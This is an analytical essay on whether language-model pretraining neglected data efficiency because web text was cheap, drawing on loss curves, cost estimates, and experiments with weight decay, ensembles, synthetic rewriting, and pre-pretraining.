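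A model's training compute alone doesn't determine how many tokens it was trained on. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). If pretraining used all 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with 20 training tokens per active parameter would have 18 trillion training tokens, and one with 400 per active parameter would have 82 trillion.

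### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

Better methods, possibly found with the help of AI, are one possible explanation for the bend in METR's chart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. But OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare compute at once. A new pretrained model, reportedly the product of two years of research, arrived around March 2026, close to the bend.

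Anthropic's curve gives this account some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes the later METR update that made this comparison. The update also widens the estimate of OpenAI's speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

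Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI's held-out text is a fairly small sample of code, and newer models may have trained on more code than older ones. In Ivanov's open models, perplexity on code and on other text rose and fell together, so the extra code is less likely to be the main cause. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, GPT-4o's loss per token would look too high, which would hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the change of pace.

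Capability indexes show no bend matching the faster fall in loss. In a short research note, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise quickly while the pretrained model hardly changes, or hardly rise while the pretrained model improves quickly. If better methods caused the faster fall in loss, a given loss now takes less text, but larger runs could produce the same curve with no gain in data efficiency.

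## Did data efficiency lag because text was cheap?

In controlled experiments, newer methods and datasets reduced the text needed for a given result only a few-fold. Researchers at OpenAI suggested an economic reason why the savings weren't larger in a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5's pretraining, which the company released in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the discussion, quotes one speaker as saying that "for decades, deep learning has been about compute efficiency". The speaker expected a new stage in which researchers would combine data savings of "10% here, 20% there".

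The team expected a change because compute no longer limited the best models it could produce. Researchers hadn't yet put as much effort into data efficiency as into compute, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs.

The full argument needs three premises:

- Text cost little beside the compute needed to train on it.
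- Researchers therefore kept methods that saved compute and passed over methods that saved only text.
- Methods that saved text were available, or would have been easy to find.

The last premise matters most, because if training equally capable models on less text is very hard, data efficiency could have lagged even if text had been expensive. The OpenAI discussion is good evidence of one company's priorities, but it doesn't test any of the three premises.

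### What did text cost beside compute?

Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each of Meta's H100 chips performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 40% of its maximum, the run took roughly 26 million GPU-hours, plus any time lost to interruptions and restarts. At $2 per GPU-hour, a price mentioned by a commenter on *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, a LessWrong discussion, the run cost about $53 million, or $3.40 per million training tokens. The commenter thought that OpenAI, which was short of chips, might value a GPU-hour at much more, which would make text even cheaper relative to compute.

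Crawled text is nearly free. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away its copies of web pages, so the main cost is choosing which pages to keep. Li and colleagues collected about 63 raw tokens for every token they kept. Running a 100-million-parameter classifier on all 63 would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 0.5% of the computation needed to train the largest Llama 3 model on one token.

Licensed text can cost more than the computing needed to train on it. A book of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, so training the largest Llama 3 model on it once costs around 45 cents. A one-dollar license for the book would cost more than twice as much.

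| Item | Estimated cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | $3.40 |
| Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | $0.07 |
| Selecting text from crawled pages | $0.02 |
| Licensing books at $1 each | $7.50 |
| Licensing books at $10 each | $75 |

The book prices are invented, but they show that text could cost more than compute even if publishers charged little. Developers could treat text as cheap only because they took most of it from the web.

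Text written to order is also expensive. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes companies that pay experts to write example answers and grading rubrics for AI developers. Each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. Most of this text is used for post-training, so its price doesn't contradict the claim that pretraining text was cheap.

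That claim is becoming less true. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the text needed doubles each year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At that rate, a run about three years later would need more than the 240 trillion raw tokens that Li and colleagues collected. Other crawls are larger, but strict filters discard most of their text.

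### Did researchers keep only what saved compute?

A method that saves text usually saves compute too. Suppose a method cuts the tokens needed by a factor of s at a fixed model size and multiplies the compute per token by k. Total compute then falls by a factor of s/k. If k is 1, a developer who cares only about compute will adopt every method that saves text.

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun competed on training time, yet they also cut the number of training tokens about 14-fold. Cheap text can therefore explain only why researchers would pass over methods that save data by using much more compute per token, such as making many passes over the text or training several models.

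Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind, called Attention Latent Feedback. When a transformer generates text, it passes each token through all its layers before starting on the next, but its lower layers can't use the previous token's results from higher layers. The new method lets each layer use the previous token's results from the same layer and higher ones.

This causes a problem in training, where the model processes all the tokens of a passage at once and the higher-layer results aren't ready when the lower layers need them. To solve this, the team ran the model over each passage twice during the last quarter of training and used results from the first run in the second. This raised total training compute by 25.3%.

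They tried the method on mixture-of-experts models with 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters, and it lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 at all three sizes. From several ordinary training runs of the smallest model, they estimated that this model would need 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss without the method. They also tested an older design, the Full-bandwidth Transformer, which feeds back only the final layer's result. The table compares both with Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun, using Jordan's estimates for Muon.

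| Method | Token saving at fixed model size (s) | Compute per token (k) | Compute saving (s/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.5-fold | at most 1.02 | about 1.47-fold |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 1.38-fold | 1.253 | 1.10-fold |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 1.18-fold | about 1.25 | 0.94-fold |

A developer who chose methods by how much compute they use would adopt Muon and reject the Full-bandwidth Transformer, although both save text. The case for Attention Latent Feedback is weaker if model size can change, because Xiong and colleagues found that spending the extra 25% of compute on a larger ordinary model with more text gives about the same benefit. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that model would have about 12% more of each. The method is therefore much more useful to developers who can't easily get 12% more text, and of little use to the rest.

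These results show that the two goals can favor different methods, but not that researchers discarded good methods for this reason. The Feedback Transformer, a 2020 latent feedback design, already gave lower layers access to higher-layer results, but it trained slowly because it had to process text one token at a time. The slow training may well have put researchers off. But the newer version also depended on finding a way to train on many tokens in parallel, so part of the delay came from a technical problem.

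Developers also had little reason to worry about how much text a model needed. As Patel points out, a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations, so even a very inefficient way of learning can be profitable.

### How much text could known methods save?

Kim and colleagues, who found that much stronger weight decay keeps large models from overfitting, also measured how much text this saves. They set no limit on compute but used only 200 million tokens of web text. The standard approach, which trains larger models for more passes over the same text but keeps the usual weight decay, reached a loss of about 3.75 at best.

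They then tuned the weight decay along with the learning rate and number of passes. The best weight decay values were between 0.8 and 3.2, compared with 0.1 for GPT-3. The fitted curve leveled off at a loss of 3.43 as model size approached infinity.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling, helped even more. The models train on the same text but start from different random parameters, so they probably learn partly different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17.

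The team expressed each result as the amount of text the tuned standard approach would have needed to match it.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data efficiency compared with the standard approach | Beyond the models trained? |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | No |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 2.29-fold | Yes |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75-fold | No |
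| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17-fold | Yes |

The five-model result is the more reliable measure of what the method can do because it doesn't depend on how infinitely large models would behave, though it still relies on a curve fitted to the standard approach at 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The total saving was roughly fivefold at all four amounts of text and showed no sign of shrinking over that eightfold range.

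The finished model doesn't have to be large. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single model of that size on both this text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even text written by one 300-million-parameter model helped a new model of the same size outperform the one that wrote it.

The compute required explains why nobody trained large models this way while text was plentiful. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train one model with 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, over 100 times as much fresh text as the ensemble used.

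### The 17.5-fold saving

The largest saving in the paper comes from continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of a finished model on narrower text. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B using only 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
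| None (original model) | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model trained on all the text, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the comparison favors the ensemble, because the other model kept the default settings. Smaller batches alone added 3.9 points without any more text, so better tuning might have raised that model's score too. The ensemble also takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, unless someone distills it. Still, the experiment shows that a few standard changes can replace tens of billions of specialized tokens, which are much harder to collect than ordinary web text.

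### Rewritten text and the slowrun

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* by having another model rewrite each page in the same 200-million-token collection up to 32 times. Mixing in the rewritten pages gave a 1.48-fold data saving on the original kind of web text. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64-fold. Inserting explanations between the parts of each page gave the largest saving, 1.80-fold. These gains added to those from ensembles.

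Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, generated the text. As with the phi models, the count of 200 million tokens leaves out that model's training data. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to survive if a developer trains the generating model on the same limited text, but their models were too small to follow instructions reliably, so they couldn't test this directly.

The slowrun, a 2026 benchmark, is a data-efficiency contest that fixes the training sample at 100 million FineWeb tokens and leaves compute essentially unlimited. Contestants can therefore use compute-heavy methods that the NanoGPT speedrun, a speed contest, penalizes. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that heavy regularization (such as strong weight decay) and ensembles keep helping in this setting long after ordinary training has begun to overfit. That supports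 the idea that known methods for improving data efficiency were available, but a contest on 100 million tokens can't show whether they would have helped a model like GPT-3, which saw 3,000 times as many.

### Penn Treebank as an earlier test

Language researchers had faced a fixed supply of text before. For years, many of them trained and tested models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text whose standard training set has only about a million words. Ho and colleagues used it as one of their three tests to estimate progress. Researchers could not add training text under the benchmark's rules, but scores still improved greatly before 2020.

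Kim and colleagues' list of the winning methods includes several that later proved useful on their 200 million tokens, such as stronger weight decay, smaller batches and ensembles. Researchers also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and made altered copies of the training text. New network designs also helped.

This history is fairly strong evidence that researchers use text efficiently when they have to. Many of them stopped focusing on methods for doing so once they had far more text than a model could read even once during training. Dropout and strong weight decay mainly prevent overfitting, which is a much smaller problem when a model sees each page only once, so researchers had good reason to leave them out of large training runs.

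But not all of the improvement on the Penn Treebank was a general gain in learning from text. Researchers had years to tune their models to the same small test, and could use more compute each year. One successful method, dynamic evaluation, kept adjusting the model's parameters as the model read the test text. This helps the model predict the rest of a document, but doesn't reduce the text needed for the original training.

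### Did data efficiency really lag?

One objection to this argument is that data efficiency didn't lag. The yearly recipes and corpora reduced compute about 15-fold and tokens 3.9-fold, but the token figure is just the square root of the compute figure, so the gap between them can't show a lag.

A rise in the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters would be better evidence of a lag in data efficiency, because it would suggest that methods had improved more at using parameters than at using text. Meta's best ratio was higher than Chinchilla's at the same compute, which suggests a small lag, but Meta and DeepMind used different text and model designs. The historical estimates are also inconclusive, since Ho and colleagues attribute most progress to data while Erdil and Besiroglu attribute most of it to compute, and they define these categories differently.

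The answer also depends on whether better text counts as better data efficiency. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that from 2022 to 2024 developers mostly scaled up models and improved their training text, while the core training methods hardly changed. It suggests that researchers may turn to better methods now that the easy improvements from data are slowing, and gives Muon and DeepSeek's more compact attention design as early signs.

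*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites large recent savings from better text. OLMo 3 matches Qwen3-32B after training on about six times fewer tokens, and BeyondWeb, a dataset of systematically reworded web pages, reportedly makes training 7.7 times faster. Neither comparison holds everything else fixed, and Qwen3-32B may have used far more text than it needed. The article also criticizes most projects for using most of their compute to train a model instead of improving its data. If so, developers neglected better text as well as better learning methods, even though a good dataset can be reused for years.

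Patel agrees that better and broader data drove most of the progress, but doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that training on a model's answers lets competitors copy its knowledge but not its secret training methods. The small gap is suggestive evidence at best, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, publish many of their methods.

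### What does human learning show?

People seem to learn language from far less text than models do. Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. The largest Llama 3 model trained on 78,000 times as many. Patel thinks some models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he estimates that the best models use close to a million times as many tokens as a person. According to Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team estimated that models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than humans.

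These ratios compare amounts of text without holding capability fixed. A large model can answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and write in many languages, which no person can do, and some of its training text went into that extra knowledge. But people can do things that models still do badly, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either side.

Patel answers three common objections to the comparison:

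- **Evolution may have done most of the training.** His reply is that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Three billion base pairs at two bits each would in fact be only about 0.75 gigabytes, which makes his point stronger. Evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in the genome, though it may have found a good design for the brain and good goals for it to learn from.
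- **People also learn from sight, sound and touch.** Patel estimates that this would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, so most of this sensory data can't be essential. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even fewer than 200 million language tokens.
- **The brain is larger than current models.** It has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. However, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need only about seven times less text than a compute-optimal one.

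The reply on evolution is weaker than it looks, because a short description of a good learning method could greatly reduce the data needed, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find one. The human example shows that much better learning from limited data is possible, but not that researchers could have found the method easily or that it would run well on today's chips.

The seven-fold limit also applies only to the training method behind that formula. Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay and found that loss fell much faster with model size, with an exponent of 1.02 compared with about 0.35 for Chinchilla. Their single models still leveled off at a fairly high loss, so size alone didn't come close to closing the gap in their experiments either.

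### Is saving text simply hard?

Some promising ideas for training models on less text have failed under closer testing. One is pre-pretraining, in which a model first learns from artificial sequences with useful structure, such as nested brackets or grids of symbols that change according to hidden rules. Researchers hope that the model will learn to track long-range patterns before it sees any language, and then need less text.

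Stern and colleagues first reproduced an earlier result with the changing grids, in which the artificial stage improved perplexity by 5.4%. When they started the token embeddings from much smaller random values, ordinary training improved enough to match it. They then tuned each method separately and allowed the artificial stage extra compute. That stage still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not with 1 billion.

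At equal compute, the artificial sequences never gave a lower loss on real text. Even when only 100 million tokens were available, training on them repeatedly worked better than using the artificial sequences. The team also found no advantage when it trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Models largely forgot what they had learned from the artificial sequences once they began training on language.

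This is a reason for caution about other small experiments on data efficiency. A method can seem to save text because the standard training it is compared with is badly tuned, or because the dataset is tiny. Kim and colleagues' result is stronger because they tuned their standard approach carefully and found a roughly constant saving on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens. But that is still less than 1% of the text GPT-3 was trained on.

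Fields where data was never cheap also suggest that the problem is hard. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's earlier life as training. Robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. Developers in these fields had strong reasons to use less data, yet their systems still learn far less efficiently than people do. But they also had to fit their models onto vehicles or robots and meet strict safety requirements, so their results are imperfect evidence of how hard it is to train language models on less text.

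### Telling neglect from difficulty

If researchers neglected data efficiency, a modest effort using known methods should produce large savings quickly. The 3.75-fold result from a single university group fits this well. If reducing the text models need is fundamentally hard, progress should slow once the known methods are in use, while models still need far more text than people. Both could be true. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 63 separate improvements of 20% each, or 121 of 10%, and more if they overlap, as improvements to language models often do.

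A fairer test would give equal effort to saving compute and saving text. Researchers could start two contests from the same model, one scored on compute and the other on unique tokens, and allow the same number of experiments in each. AI agents would make this practical, since Prime Intellect's agents ran about 10,000 experiments for the NanoGPT speedrun. If the text contest cut token use much further than the compute contest did, neglect would better explain the lag in data efficiency. If both cut token use by similar amounts, the emphasis on compute would have done little to hold data efficiency back.

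The savings also need testing on much more text. The table shows the estimated compute for Kim and colleagues' five-model ensemble at larger scales, assuming the same ratio of parameters to tokens and 16 passes over the text.

| Unique tokens | Parameters in each model | Training compute | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 1.4 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/2,300 of GPT-3's |
| 10 billion | 70 billion | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP | about the same as GPT-3's |
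| 100 billion | 700 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | slightly less than the largest Llama 3 model's |
| 15 trillion | 105 trillion | 7.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 20,000 times the largest Llama 3 model's |

A large developer could easily run the test at 10 billion tokens, and probably at 100 billion. If the 3.75-fold saving held at 100 billion, the ensemble would match the standard approach trained on 375 billion unique tokens. Meta used about the same compute to train a model on 15.6 trillion tokens. For anyone who already has that much text, the experiment would be worth running only to find out whether the method works.
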